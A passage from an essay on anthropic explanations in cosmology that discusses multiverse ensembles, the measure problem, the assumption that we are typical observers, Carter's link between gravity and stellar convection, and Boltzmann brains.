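Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that a single universe would have had some small chance of permitting life. Ruyant does not, for reasons other than Mellor's doubts about chances without a history. He points out that a theory of a single universe need not include a random process that sets the constants. Physicists measure the constants and put the values into the theory, which then predicts a universe fit for life at least as well as an ensemble does.

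We could recover the figure of one in a thousand by treating the single-universe hypothesis as a thousand rival theories, one for each setting, and dividing its probability equally among them. But the figure would then come from our decision to divide it equally, and Ruyant sees no good reason why we must. He notes that the ensemble has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide how to distribute probability over its members. He thinks a fair competitor to the ensemble would be a theory of one universe that explains its constants, which physicists may not have thought of yet. So he rejects the inference from fine-tuning to other universes, but he also denies that the this-universe objection is a good reason to reject it.

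## Whether the ensemble must be real and have a probability measure

Ruyant's remark that someone has to decide how to distribute probability over an ensemble matters for explanation as well as for evidence. Whether or not fine-tuning is a reason to believe in other universes, critics of Carter's proposal usually say that an ensemble can explain something only if the other universes exist and the ensemble has a probability measure.

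### Possible universes and existing ones

Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner, in *Multiverses and Cosmology*, distinguish the space of all possible universes from the universes that exist. Each point in this space is a complete history with its own constants and initial conditions. They describe what exists with a function f, which gives the number of times each possible universe occurs. If only our universe exists, f is one for ours and zero for every other possible universe.

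Like Leslie, they hold that only a collection of existing universes can explain, without fine-tuning, why ours permits life. The space of possibilities is the same whether there is one universe or a trillion, so citing it only restates that the constants might have been different, which is what made their values puzzling. Bostrom agrees in *Anthropic Bias* that an ensemble of merely possible universes "would not do".

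Stoeger and colleagues also ask for a process that generates the universes. They argue that unconnected universes would have no reason to share laws or for their constants to follow a pattern, so an ensemble regular enough for us to describe must have a common cause. But they concede that science could not explain why this process operates and not another, so their own explanation also leaves something unexplained. A generating process would give us a reason to believe in the ensemble, as Earman and McMullin wanted, but the ensemble might still explain something without one.

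### Lewis's worlds

Modal realism, David Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours, would meet the requirement that the ensemble be real, without any help from physics. If Lewis was right, there are worlds with every curvature of space and every strength of the nuclear force, though none affects another. Anyone who accepts this might seem able to explain anything anthropically.

That is not so, because selection still explains only what observers need. The muon's mass would remain puzzling if observers could live with any value of it. Carter also varied only the constants and initial conditions and kept the known laws of physics, whereas Lewis's worlds include every consistent set of laws. Some of them therefore contain observers in strongly curved space, or minds that depend on radio waves, as Smith imagined. The worlds with observers have hardly any physical features in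 common. Lewis's ensemble therefore guarantees that the other universes exist but makes it much harder to show that their observers must see what we see.

If we restricted the question to worlds with our laws, modal realism would help to explain why observers there find space nearly flat, provided that physicists can show that such observers need nearly flat space. But this explanation is easy to give, since nothing we might observe could count against the existence of the other worlds. Stoeger and colleagues make this complaint about multiverse hypotheses in general. They argue that these hypotheses, as they stand, can explain "anything at all" that we already know but predict nothing new.

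Even the claim that all possible universes exist may need an explanation. Grover (1998), in *Cosmological fecundity*, distinguishes local from global possibilities. A local possibility concerns one universe and leaves open what else exists. For example, besides ours there might be an isolated universe that consists only of an iron sphere inscribed with the London telephone directory. A global possibility specifies everything that exists and everything that does not. That our universe exists alone is one global possibility, and that every local possibility is realised is another. We can then ask why so many universes exist. Lewis would answer that it could not have been otherwise, since he did not think it a matter of chance which worlds there are. Someone who accepts that all possible universes exist, but does not accept his theory of possibility, cannot give that answer.

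The claim that everything possible exists covers many hypotheses. Stoeger and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions f are above zero for every possible universe. For example, each universe might occur once, or those with strong gravity might occur a million times and the rest once. The choice of f matters for a feature that only most observers see, but not for one that every observer must see.

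### One selection effect with two measures

Carter was right that we can bypass the choice of a measure for features common to all cognizable universes. If every bottle in a cellar contains red wine, we will get red wine however we choose a bottle. But if some contain white, our chances of getting red depend on how we choose.

Suppose that observers can exist only if a certain coupling constant, a pure number that gives the strength of a force, is below 10⁻³⁸. Suppose also that its measured value is 6 × 10⁻³⁹. To explain why the value is so close to the limit, we calculate what share of the permitted universes have a value within two powers of ten of the limit, between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³⁸.

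One simple measure gives equal weight to equal intervals of the constant. The permitted values run from 0 to 10⁻³⁸, and those below 10⁻⁴⁰ take up a hundredth of that interval, so the share is

1 − 10⁻⁴⁰/10⁻³⁸ = 99 per cent.

Another simple measure gives equal weight to each power of ten, starting at 10⁻⁶⁰. There are 22 powers of ten between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻³⁸, and two of them are close enough to the limit. The share is now

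2/22 ≈ 9 per cent.

The selection effect is the same with both measures, since observers never find a value above 10⁻³⁸. With the first measure, nearly all permitted universes have a value close to the limit, so selection explains the value we observe. With the second, most have a value less than a hundredth of the limit, so selection doesn't explain why ours is so close to it.

The second result also depends on where the range starts. The share is 50 per cent if the range starts at 10⁻⁴² and 1 per cent if it starts at 10⁻²³⁸. If the range has no lower end, the total weight is infinite and the share is undefined.

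The choice of measure even affects whether there was a puzzle at all. Suppose the constant could have been as large as 1 in universes without observers.

| Measure | Share of all universes that permit observers | Share of permitted universes close to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per unit of value, from 0 to 1 | 10⁻³⁸ | 99% |
| Equal weight per power of ten, from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 1 | 37% | 9% |

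Universes that permit observers are extremely rare under the first measure. Under the second, more than a third of universes permit them, so even if only one universe existed, it would not be very surprising that it permits observers.

In *Life, the Multiverse, and Fine-Tuning*, Helbig distinguishes fine-tuning from improbability. A pocket watch is fine-tuned, because it would stop working if its parts were arranged slightly differently, but a working watch is not improbable. Physicists can work out whether life depends sensitively on a constant without a probability measure, but they need one to say whether the constant's value was unlikely. Helbig thinks physicists have confused these two questions in the case of curvature, and that our nearly flat universe is not unlikely when the probabilities are properly understood. If he is right, Carter's main example gave less reason to invoke an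 ensemble than it seemed to.

We can't find the right weights for a finite collection of existing universes by counting them, because we can't see the others. Jeremy Butterfield (2026), a philosopher of physics at Cambridge, points out in *The Multiverse* that we normally check probabilities against frequencies, such as the proportion of tosses that land heads. We observe only our own universe's value for each constant, which is too little to estimate even an average. A theory of how universes form could supply the weights instead, if we had independent reasons to trust it, but Carter's ensemble of 1974 came with no such theory.

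### Infinitely many universes

Making the ensemble infinite may not avoid these difficulties. Mosterin argues in *Anthropic explanations in cosmology* that not everything has to happen somewhere in an infinite ensemble, so infinitely many different universes need not include one like ours. There are infinitely many even numbers, all different, but none of them is seven. Similarly, there could be infinitely many universes that differ in curvature but are all too curved for galaxies to form.

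This objection does not apply to Carter's ensemble, because he defined it to include every combination of constants and initial conditions. But if a physical process generates the ensemble, its defenders have to show that the process can produce universes like ours. Showing that it produces a large number of universes is not enough.

Features of measure zero, such as perfect flatness in Ellis's model, will probably be missing even from an infinite ensemble. The whole cognizable subset can also have measure zero. Suppose that a constant can take any positive value and that equal intervals have equal weight. Every finite range then makes up a zero share of the total. If observers can exist only within a finite range, the share of cognizable universes that have feature F is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Earman notes that when the relevant weight is zero the argument needs "a more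 elaborate ploy".

Stoeger and colleagues doubt that infinitely many universes could exist. They define an infinite collection as unbounded and indeterminate in number, and they argue that anything that physically exists must be determinate and complete. They add that a process could not reach infinity by adding one universe at a time. They cite the mathematician David Hilbert, who held that the infinite occurs nowhere in reality, but they acknowledge that many philosophers and mathematicians disagree.

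Their argument is not convincing. The whole numbers have no last member, but it is clear which numbers they include. An infinite collection of universes could likewise be definite in every detail. The point about adding universes one at a time would not apply to a space that was infinite from the start. In any case, the problem of proportions arises for any process that produces universes without end, so it does not require a completed infinity.

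### The measure problem in eternal inflation

Eternal inflation is such a process. It keeps producing new universes of every type it can produce, so infinitely many universes have F and infinitely many lack it. The proportion with F is then infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. Physicists therefore count universes up to some cutoff, calculate the proportion, and see what value it approaches as they move the cutoff further away.

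In an infinite ensemble, the proportion of universes with a given property can depend on the order in which we count them. Whole numbers show why. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, half of them are even. We can also list them as 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12 and so on, with two even numbers after each odd one. Every number still appears exactly once, but the proportion of even numbers now approaches two thirds. The usual order seems more natural for numbers, but universes have no equally natural order, because relativity provides no single clock for all of space-time.

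A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the number of universes doubles every billion years, and half are type A and half type B. Observers appear after 10 billion years in type A and after 13 billion years in type B.

If we count everything that has happened by a certain date, type A universes have had three billion more years in which to qualify. The number of universes grows by a factor of 2³ in that time, so type A universes with observers outnumber those of type B by eight to one. The ratio is the same however late the date is. If we instead follow each universe from its own beginning, the ratio is one to one. The history of the universes does not determine which method we should use.

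Cosmologists call this the measure problem. They have proposed dozens of solutions, including these:

- The **proper-time cutoff** counts everything up to a given time on clocks that move with the expanding space. This is the first method in the model, but real inflation multiplies space enormously in a tiny fraction of a second, not twofold in a billion years. Very young universes therefore outnumber older ones so heavily that we should expect to live much sooner after the big bang than we do. Physicists have rejected the measure because of this "youngness paradox".
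- The **scale-factor cutoff** measures time by how much space has expanded. Once inflation has ended in a universe, a few billion years add little expansion, so young universes no longer dominate. But a slight change to the rule brings the youngness paradox back, and a slight change in the other direction makes most observers Boltzmann brains, which are isolated brains that form by random fluctuation in cold, empty space.
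- The **stationary measure** starts the clock for each type of process when that process settles into steady growth. It avoids the youngness paradox, but in 2010 a group that included Guth, Linde and Vilenkin reported that it predicts extreme values for the strength of gravity and for the irregularities in the early universe.
- The **causal diamond measure**, which the physicist Raphael Bousso proposed in 2006, counts only the region that a single observer could in principle both affect and receive signals from. This region is finite, but the results depend on the probabilities one assigns to its possible starting states.

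Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin pointed out that wherever we put the cutoff, some observers reach it in the middle of their lives. Under most schemes, the end of a life that would last another five billion years counts only about half as much as the present. Some physicists concluded that time has an even chance of ending within the next few billion years. Guth and Vanchurin replied that the halving comes from the method of counting and need not reflect a physical event.

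No measure is generally accepted. Physicists mostly choose between measures by discarding those that make absurd or false predictions. This is a reasonable test, but if we adopt a measure because it makes our observations ordinary, we cannot then use it to explain why they are ordinary. In 2026 Butterfield still thought the theory too speculative for a rigorous definition of probability over its universes. He adds that even with several well-defined candidates, it is very unclear how we could gather evidence about which is correct.

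### Whether we are typical observers

Even if physicists agreed on a measure, the statistical version of Carter's argument would still have to assume that our universe is not an unusual member of the cognizable subset. In *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, Alexander Vilenkin's version of this assumption, the principle of mediocrity, is that our civilisation is typical of all civilisations in the ensemble. This means multiplying the probability of each type of universe by the number of civilisations it contains. If type A is twice as common as type B, but a type B universe has ten times as many civilisations, the odds are five to one that we live in a type B universe.

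In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) object that nobody selected us at random. They imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber humans. If there are H humans and J Jovians, a random member of the two populations is human with probability H/(H + J). With a thousand Jovians for every human, we could then reject the theory by 1,001 to 1 without looking at Jupiter, which is absurd.

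The calculation would be right if someone had drawn one being at random from the solar system and found a human. But Hartle and Srednicki argue that people who notice they are human have not made a random draw. If they had, the two physicists both being human would count against the Jovians twice. They call the assumption of a random draw the selection fallacy. In their view, we should ask only how probable a theory makes it that our data exist somewhere, and ignore what other observers might see.

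Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, reply that mediocrity need not rule out the Jovians. Their reply works only for those who accept the self-indication rule, which gives the theory with Jovians an initial advantage of 1,001 to 1 because it contains 1,001 times as many observers. Learning that we are human then cancels this advantage exactly.

Don Page of the University of Alberta found a more serious problem with the alternative. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), he compares two theories of a universe with 1,000 regions, each with its own observer. In the first theory, one observer sees result D₁ and the other 999 see D₂. The second theory reverses the numbers. If we see D₁, our observation favours neither theory by Hartle and Srednicki's rule, because both make it certain that somebody sees D₁. Page would treat our observation as a random one of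 the thousand, which favours the second theory by 999 to 1.

In a large enough universe, nearly every possible reading of every instrument occurs somewhere. If a theory had to predict only that our readings occur somewhere, observations could hardly ever distinguish between theories of such universes. Hartle and Srednicki accept that our data cannot distinguish between models that make those data certain to exist somewhere. Page thinks that much of cosmology would then cease to be an observational science. He notes that Carter regarded Hartle and Srednicki's approach as an example of the autocentric principle.

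Page's objection requires only that we be uncertain which region is ours, not that we were assigned to it by a random draw. He agrees that there was no draw, and compares the case to Everett's quantum theory, in which all branches occur but physicists still calculate the probability of seeing each result. This uncertainty seems a good reason to use some probability distribution over observers, though not always a uniform one.

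Predictions also depend on which group we assume we are typical of. Garriga and Vilenkin describe a universe with equal numbers of large and small civilisations, whose members do not know which kind they belong to. Suppose that large ones have 900 citizens and small ones 100, and that each has one astronomer. An astronomer should think it 50 per cent likely that her civilisation is large. An ordinary citizen should think it 90 per cent likely, because nine out of ten citizens live in large ones. Garriga and Vilenkin say the answers differ because the astronomer and the citizen know different things about themselves. Ideally, they say, we should compare ourselves only with observers who have exactly the same information as we do. In practice we have to use wider groups, and should assume we are typical of them unless we have evidence that we are not. If everyone does this, more people will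 guess right than wrong.

Smolin considers the principle of mediocrity "too ambiguous to be useful". He argues that if a prediction based on it failed, we might learn only that the principle is unreliable, and the theory of the ensemble could survive.

Hartle and Srednicki later proposed a way to make the assumption explicit, and Butterfield recommends it. Physicists would test three things together: a theory of the ensemble, a description of our situation as observers, and a probability distribution over the observers we might be, given that description. The distribution can be even, which amounts to assuming that we are typical, or uneven. Physicists could then combine a theory that predicts vast numbers of Boltzmann brains with the assumption that we are not among them, and they would judge the combination as a whole.

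*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) applies this method to a simplified multiverse. When the theory was held fixed, assuming that we are typical made our data at least as probable as any alternative assumption did. But *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) warns that this may not hold when several theories are compared, because an uneven distribution combined with a different theory may make our data more probable. Different combinations of assumptions can also predict the same observations, in which case a successful prediction could not show whether we are typical.

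## Two early uses: the weakness of gravity and the uniformity of the universe

In 1974 Carter applied his proposal to the weakness of gravity. Collins and Hawking (1973), in *Why is the universe isotropic*, had already used an ensemble to answer a question about initial conditions, namely why the universe looks almost exactly the same in every direction. Both explanations depend on what observers need, and astronomers can now check some of the claims that were guesses in the 1970s.

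### The line between red and blue stars

Heat can travel from the centre of a star to its surface by radiation, as light works its way out through the gas, or by convection, as hot gas rises and cooler gas sinks. According to Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, stars in our universe below about 0.35 solar masses are convective, while radiation carries the heat in those above about 1.5 solar masses. The Sun, which lies in between, transports heat both ways.

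Most properties of stars scale up or down as the strength of gravity changes. Carter noticed that the division between blue radiative stars and red convective ones is an exception, because both kinds exist only if gravity is close to its actual strength.

The derivation uses Planck units again, so the gravitational coupling constant is mₚ², and it drops numerical factors. The fine-structure constant, 1/137, is α.

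1. Take a star with a mass of about 1/mₚ². Free electrons scatter its light on the way out, and this limits its luminosity to L ~ mₑ²/(α²mₚ).
2. The pressure of the gas has to balance gravity, so the star's radius is R ~ 1/(mₚT), where T is the temperature at the centre.
3. A hot surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, Tₛ. Therefore Tₛ⁴ ~ L/R² ~ mₑ²mₚT²/α².
4. The centre must be hot enough for protons to fuse despite their electric repulsion, which requires T ~ α²mₚ. Therefore Tₛ⁴ ~ α²mₑ²mₚ³.
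5. Gas becomes nearly transparent once it is cool enough for electrons to rejoin nuclei and for atoms to form molecules. This happens near a critical temperature proportional to the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom, α²mₑ. If radiation alone would leave the surface cooler than this, convection starts and brings up enough heat to keep it near the critical temperature.
6. The dividing line therefore falls among ordinary stars if Tₛ ~ α²mₑ, which means α²mₑ²mₚ³ ~ α⁸mₑ⁴, or mₚ³ ~ α⁶mₑ².
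7. Dividing by mₚ² and squaring gives mₚ² ~ α¹²(mₑ/mₚ)⁴.

The right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹, and the measured coupling is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. With the numerical factors from Carter's papers, the calculated surface temperature of the star in step 1 is about 11,000 kelvin, somewhat hotter than real stars of that mass, and the critical temperature is about 3,000 kelvin. Smaller stars are more opaque, so less light gets out and their surfaces are cool enough for convection to take over.

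Every hydrogen-burning star would be red and convective if gravity were much weaker than this, and blue and radiative if it were somewhat stronger. The twelfth power also makes the line very sensitive to the strength of the electric force, since raising α by a fifth would multiply the right-hand side by about nine.

In 1967 Carter had put the line at mₚ ~ α⁹. He had assumed that protons must overcome their electric repulsion to fuse, but they actually tunnel through it from further away, and he corrected the formula in his postscript forty years later. The two versions agree in our universe because mₑ/mₚ happens to be close to α^(3/2). An argument about an ensemble also has to cover universes where the electron has a different mass, and there the two versions give different results.

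### Carr and Rees's version

Bernard Carr and Martin Rees simplified Carter's relation in *The anthropic principle and the structure of the physical world* (1979), as Page (2003) recounts in *Anthropic Estimates of the Charge and Mass of the Proton*. Carr and Rees combined it with a second rough relation, mₑ/mₚ ~ 10α², which they derived from several coincidences in nuclear physics that observers may need. The result is mₚ² ~ 10⁴α²⁰, or mₚ² ~ α²⁰ without the numerical factor.

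| Form of the relation | Predicted coupling | Measured value divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| α¹²(mₑ/mₚ)⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2.9 |
| 10⁴α²⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3.2 |
| α²⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴³ | 32,000 |

Later writers often quote the short form. The review *Fundamental constants* describes it as numerically satisfied in our universe, although it is off by more than four powers of ten. Carter's own form is far more accurate. As Page writes it, convective stars strictly require the coupling to be *smaller* than the right-hand side, and ours is three times larger. But the derivation ignores factors much bigger than three, so this discrepancy means little.

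### From convective stars to planets

So far the argument does not involve observers, but Carter connected it to them through a guess about planets. A young star shrinks for a long time before it begins to burn hydrogen, and at first it is highly convective. Small stars stay convective until the burning starts, while larger ones stop convecting well before then. Carter suggested that planets might form only around stars that go through such a phase.

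He admitted that this was highly speculative. His one piece of evidence was that large stars keep much more of their spin than small ones. He presumably thought that a slowly turning star had passed its spin on to planets, since planets carry almost all the angular momentum of the solar system. Astronomers now explain the slow spin of small stars differently. Convection near a star's surface helps to generate a magnetic field, and gas streaming out along the field slows the star whether or not it has planets.

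If Carter's guess was right, much stronger gravity would mean no convective stars, no planets and presumably no observers. This sets only an upper limit on gravity's strength, so he combined it with his measure, which favours coupling constants fairly close to one. Carter wrote that, on these two assumptions, the order of magnitude of gravity "would be explained completely".

Carr and Rees made the second assumption less important by adding a lower limit. Only radiative stars seem to end as supernovae, the explosions that scatter heavy elements into space. If gravity were much weaker, there would be no radiative stars, and so perhaps no material for planets or people. With a limit on each side, selection alone would keep gravity near the dividing line, which answers Dirac's complaint that the very large number still needed explaining.

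Even then, the limits apply to a combination of constants, not to gravity alone. If α were 50% larger, the dividing line would be 130 times higher, and a universe with gravity 130 times stronger than ours could have both kinds of star.

### Planets around hot stars

When Carter wrote, nobody had found a planet outside the solar system. *Planetary-mass companions to a retired B star BD+37 3172* (2025) reports more than 5,600 known planets around stars of up to 2.2 solar masses. Far fewer are known around heavier stars, partly because the usual method looks for small shifts in a star's spectral lines. Hot, fast-spinning stars have few usable lines, so astronomers often search around heavy stars that have already aged into cooler giants.

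Direct images avoid this problem. *A wide-orbit giant planet in the high-mass b Centauri binary system* (Janson, Gratton and colleagues, 2021) reports an image of a planet of about 11 Jupiter masses around a pair of stars with a combined mass of six to ten Suns. The brighter star has a surface temperature of about 18,000 kelvin. The planet is 560 times as far from the pair as Earth is from the Sun. It appeared in an image from 2000, but the observers had assumed that anything so faint was a background star. Janson and colleagues showed that it moves across the sky with the pair.

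Such planets are not isolated cases. *DIPSY* (2025) reports that the first half of the same survey covered 34 young, hot stars with a median mass of 4.8 Suns. The results imply that about 11 per cent of such stars have a companion too light to be a star. *The Companions to B and A Stars Snapshot (C-BASS) Survey* (2026) gives a figure of about 10 per cent for giant planets between 10 and 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

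These planets count against Carter's guess only if their stars never had the convective phase he meant. Carter himself wrote that larger stars leave this phase early, and in standard models a star of several solar masses passes through it very briefly or not at all. Planets therefore do not need a star that stays convective until it reaches the main sequence. A defender could say that a brief phase is enough, but then it is much less clear that stronger gravity would prevent planets from forming.

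The evidence on planets like the Earth is less favourable to hot stars. *Small and Close-In Planets are Uncommon Around A-type Stars* (2024) reports a search that found none around stars somewhat hotter and heavier than the Sun. At most about nine in a thousand of these stars can have a close-in planet with two to four times the Earth's radius. The limit for planets of one to two Earth radii is much looser, at about 190 in a thousand. Giant planets in small orbits also become rare around stars above 1.9 solar masses, and almost none have been found around stars above three.

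Janson and colleagues suggest that the harsh radiation from massive stars disperses the disc of gas and dust around them before planets can form or move inwards. This explanation does not involve convection inside the star. If it is correct, a universe with only blue stars might have few habitable planets, and Carter would have been right about the danger but wrong about its cause, much as Jordan was about the masses of stars. Testing this would require working out how the lifetime of a disc changes with the strength of gravity, because the blue stars in such a universe would have different masses from those in ours.

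### How strong gravity could be

Without the planet premise, the best-understood upper limit on gravity comes from the lifetimes of stars. In *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, Adams (2019) reviews what a universe needs for working stars and planets, and finds that the constants can vary over a considerable range. His earlier *Constraints on Alternate Universes* (2015) applies such requirements to the strengths of gravity and electricity. Stars must be hot enough to warm a habitable planet and must last for 10³³ units of atomic time, roughly a billion years in our universe. Planets must also weigh less than stars. A fairly wide range of values meets all these conditions.

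Sandora calculates that the proton's mass in Planck units could be about 134 times larger before all stars burned out too soon for life to evolve. The gravitational coupling is the square of that mass, so gravity could be about 18,000 times stronger.

Carter's measure would then lead us to expect a coupling much closer to that limit. Sandora's own calculation gives the same result. He assumes that life can exist around any star that lasts long enough, and finds that only about one in 100,000 observers, counted across universes with different constants, would find gravity as weak as ours.

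He also tries a condition very close to Carter's. A star near the dividing line has a surface temperature related to the energies of chemical bonds, so its light is suitable for photosynthesis. Observers may need this coincidence because they depend on photosynthesis, rather than because they need planets. But if he requires photosynthesis without the limit on lifetimes, only one observer in two million has gravity as weak as ours, because α and the electron's mass can change to compensate for stronger gravity. Our constants are typical under only one of the conditions he tries individually, which is that life depends on the total entropy a planet processes while its star shines.

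Carter's premise may even be backwards. Sandora lists reasons to suspect that fully convective stars are bad for life, since their convection produces flares and radiation that can strip a planet of its atmosphere. Nobody yet knows whether this makes their planets uninhabitable.

Adams describes a stranger possibility, that black holes could supply the energy for life. Black holes lose energy as radiation, but far too slowly to matter in our universe. If gravity were some twenty powers of ten stronger, a black hole with the mass of a typical star in that universe would be hot enough to drive chemistry on a planet and could last long enough for life to evolve. Its output would be tiny, and Adams chose the minimum output arbitrarily. But a measure that favours couplings near one would give such universes far more weight than ours, so if anything lives in them, Carter's assumptions lead us to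 expect to be in one of them.

### Why the sky is the same in every direction

The background radiation left over from the hot early universe has nearly the same temperature in every direction. In the 1970s astronomers knew that it varies by no more than about one part in a thousand. They now know that it varies by closer to one part in 100,000, apart from an effect of our own motion. Unless we are at a special place, this uniformity means that the universe on a large scale is expanding at the same rate in all directions.

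Collins and Hawking asked whether a universe that began in a chaotic state would have become as uniform as ours. They considered only homogeneous universes, in which every place is like every other at any given time. Such a universe can still expand faster in one direction than another, or rotate. They found that, among all homogeneous universes, those that become more and more even over time have measure zero.

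Hawking, in *The Anisotropy of the Universe at Large Times*, a talk he gave at the same Cracow meeting as Carter, explained the result by comparing expansion rates:

- **Faster than escape velocity.** Matter soon thins out so much that its gravity no longer matters, and some of the differences between directions then grow.
- **Almost exactly escape velocity.** The differences die away.
- **Slower than escape velocity.** The differences shrink until the universe reaches its maximum size, but it then collapses.

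An old universe is therefore likely to look uniform only if it started expanding at very nearly the escape velocity. In Hawking's example, if the expansion had been slower by one part in 10¹² when the temperature was 10¹⁰ kelvin, the universe would have begun to collapse when it was 1/3,000 of its present size and still at 10,000 kelvin.

To explain this precision, Collins and Hawking supposed that there are infinitely many universes with all possible initial conditions. As in Carter's argument about curvature, only those that expand at nearly the escape velocity form galaxies and last long enough for life. Collins and Hawking added that these universes also come to expand evenly in every direction. So their answer to why the universe is the same in every direction, as quoted by Ellis, was "because we are here".

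Ellis remarks that this answer seems to reverse cause and effect, and that it made many people suspicious of anthropic reasoning. Hawking put it more clearly in his talk, where he said that the evenness of the universe and our existence both result from the expansion rate. Similarly, cold weather causes both ice on a pond and frost on the grass. On this account, observers do not need evenness itself, but they could hardly exist in an uneven universe, because the expansion rate that allows them to exist also produces evenness.

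The measure-zero result is less of a difficulty for this explanation than it appears, because our universe only has to look even after 14 billion years. A small range of expansion rates would allow that, and a range can have positive measure. The result concerns universes that become perfectly even after an infinite time. Such a universe must have exactly the escape velocity, and even an infinite ensemble might contain none.

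The physicist Leonid Grishchuk raised a more serious objection in the discussion after Hawking's talk. Homogeneous universes are a narrow class, and adding irregularities from place to place could change the conclusions drastically. Hawking replied that a single growing disturbance is enough to prove that evenness is unstable. This defends the instability result, but the explanation also requires that universes with galaxies become even. For that, every important kind of disturbance has to die away or start out small. Irregularities in density don't necessarily start out small, and they grow when a universe expands at the escape velocity, which is how galaxies form.

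### Inflation as a rival explanation

Hawking thought it would be difficult to explain the expansion rate by anything that happened in the early universe, because the differences then were so small. But inflation in the early universe explains it by making curvature negligible, which brings the expansion rate close to the escape velocity. Differences in the expansion rate between directions fade even faster than curvature. In the simplest case, their effect on the expansion falls by a factor of 64 each time distances double, or by about 10¹⁶² over ninety doublings. Inflation also explains why opposite sides of the sky have the same temperature, since both grew from one region that was small enough to reach a common temperature before inflation began.

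Inflation does not contradict Collins and Hawking's theorem, which applies only to matter that meets certain physically reasonable conditions. The field that drives inflation does not meet them because it has a large negative pressure. Hawking came close to the idea of inflation in the same discussion. Someone asked about a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that can speed up the expansion, and he answered that a large positive one would even out the universe but prevent galaxies from forming. In inflation, the energy evens out the universe and then decays, so galaxies can form later.

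Measurements of curvature give some reason to prefer inflation. Galaxies could have formed even if curvature now affected the expansion about as much as matter does, but its actual effect is at most one or two per cent as large. If selection is the whole explanation, and all curvatures that allow galaxies are equally likely, then only one or two observers in a hundred should find space as flat as we do. Inflation makes such flatness almost certain. On those assumptions, the evidence favours inflation by between 50 and 100 to 1.

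### Our world as a rare fluctuation

In the nineteenth century, physicists had already used selection to explain initial conditions. According to the second law of thermodynamics, differences in temperature even out over time and entropy, a measure of disorder, increases. If the universe has existed forever, it should have reached equilibrium long ago. Bettini traces the anthropic answer to the English physicist Samuel Tolver Preston, who suggested in 1879 that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and that we live in an exceptional region with many hot stars. Since we exist, he argued, we must be "in a part which is suited to the conditions of life".

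In 1894 the physicist George FitzGerald asked why the solar system and the universe are not in equilibrium. Boltzmann replied in *Nature* the following year with the theory of chance regions, which he credited to his old assistant, Ignaz Schütz. In this theory, our world is slowly returning to equilibrium while other worlds form elsewhere. Boltzmann repeated the argument at least twice in later years without mentioning Schütz.

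Like Carter's proposal, Boltzmann's theory combines a vast collection with selection. It has an advantage over Carter's because Boltzmann did not have to invent a measure. His theory of heat already supplied the probabilities, but those probabilities defeat the explanation.

### More order than observers need

In Boltzmann's theory, the probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is about e^(−ΔS), with entropy in natural units, so small fluctuations are much more common than large ones. The theory fails Rees's test because a fluctuation that produced only the solar system would be enough for us to exist, and would be far more probable than one that produced the billions of ordered galaxies we see.

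An observer doesn't strictly need even a solar system. A fluctuation could assemble a single Boltzmann brain, with false memories of a life on Earth, that lasts just long enough to have a thought. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Suppose that assembling it lowers the entropy by a hundred units per atom, or 10²⁸ in total. The probability of such a fluctuation is then extremely small, but still far greater than the probability of one that produces both the brain and a world around it.

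Someone who believed Boltzmann's theory should therefore conclude that she is probably such a brain. But then her memories of physics would be false, and she would have no reason to believe the theory. This is why cosmologists usually reject a theory that makes most observers Boltzmann brains, rather than accept that they might be such brains themselves.

Penrose's estimate of the entropy of the early universe shows how large the excess of order is. Gravity makes matter clump, so smoothly spread matter has low entropy, and matter in a black hole has the most entropy possible. A black hole's entropy is 4π times the square of its mass in Planck units. The matter in the visible universe has a mass of about 10⁶¹ units, so as a single black hole it would have an entropy of about 10¹²³. The smooth early universe had negligible entropy by comparison. If every microscopic arrangement of the matter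 is equally likely, the chance of such a smooth beginning is about one in 10 to the power of 10¹²³.

Observers need much less smoothness than this. A smooth region with a tenth of the radius would contain a thousandth of the matter and still include enormous numbers of galaxies. A black hole made from that matter would have a millionth of the entropy, so the chance of getting the smaller region would be about one in 10 to the power of 10¹¹⁷. That is larger than the chance of getting the full region by a factor of about 10 to the power of 10¹²³, because subtracting 10¹¹⁷ from 10¹²³ hardly changes it. If selection were the only explanation, we should expect chaos a short way beyond our galaxy.

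The same objection applies to Collins and Hawking's ensemble if it includes all possible initial conditions. Their calculation avoids it by considering only homogeneous universes, in which one region cannot be smooth while the rest are chaotic. If the ensemble also includes irregular universes, universes with a single smooth patch should vastly outnumber those that are smooth throughout, at least if every arrangement has equal weight.

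Inflation could explain the universe's uniformity, because it can spread the smoothness of one tiny patch over the whole visible sky, as it does in Linde's domains. Penrose replies that a patch able to inflate must already be extraordinarily ordered. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into one, so inflation cannot turn a large number of disordered beginnings into a much smaller number of smooth universes. Defenders of inflation answer that the right comparison is with a patch that contains hardly any matter at first, not with all the matter we now see. The disagreement is largely about the measure on possible beginnings. Penrose prefers a new law of physics that would require the universe to start smooth. Carter also said he would be happier with a deeper explanation of this kind.

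The objection generalises Rees's test of the Earth's orbit. An ensemble explains a feature only to the degree that observers need it, unless a physical process produces the excess along with what they need, or the measure already favours the excess. Selection can explain why there is enough order for a galaxy, but not why the order extends across the whole sky.

How well Carter's explanation of gravity's weakness works depends on whether planets need convective stars. If they do, the measured coupling is within a factor of three of the limit, and the explanation passes. If observers need only long-lived stars, the limit is about 10⁻³⁴. With Carter's measure, selection would then explain why gravity is at least that weak, but not why it is another four powers of ten weaker.

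## The cosmological constant as a test

Physicists knew that gravity is weak and that the sky looks uniform long before anyone used an ensemble to explain these facts. The cosmological constant is a better test, because physicists used selection to roughly estimate its size before astronomers had measured it. The physicists also gave a reason for their choice of measure, which Carter had not done in his account of gravity.

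### The energy of empty space

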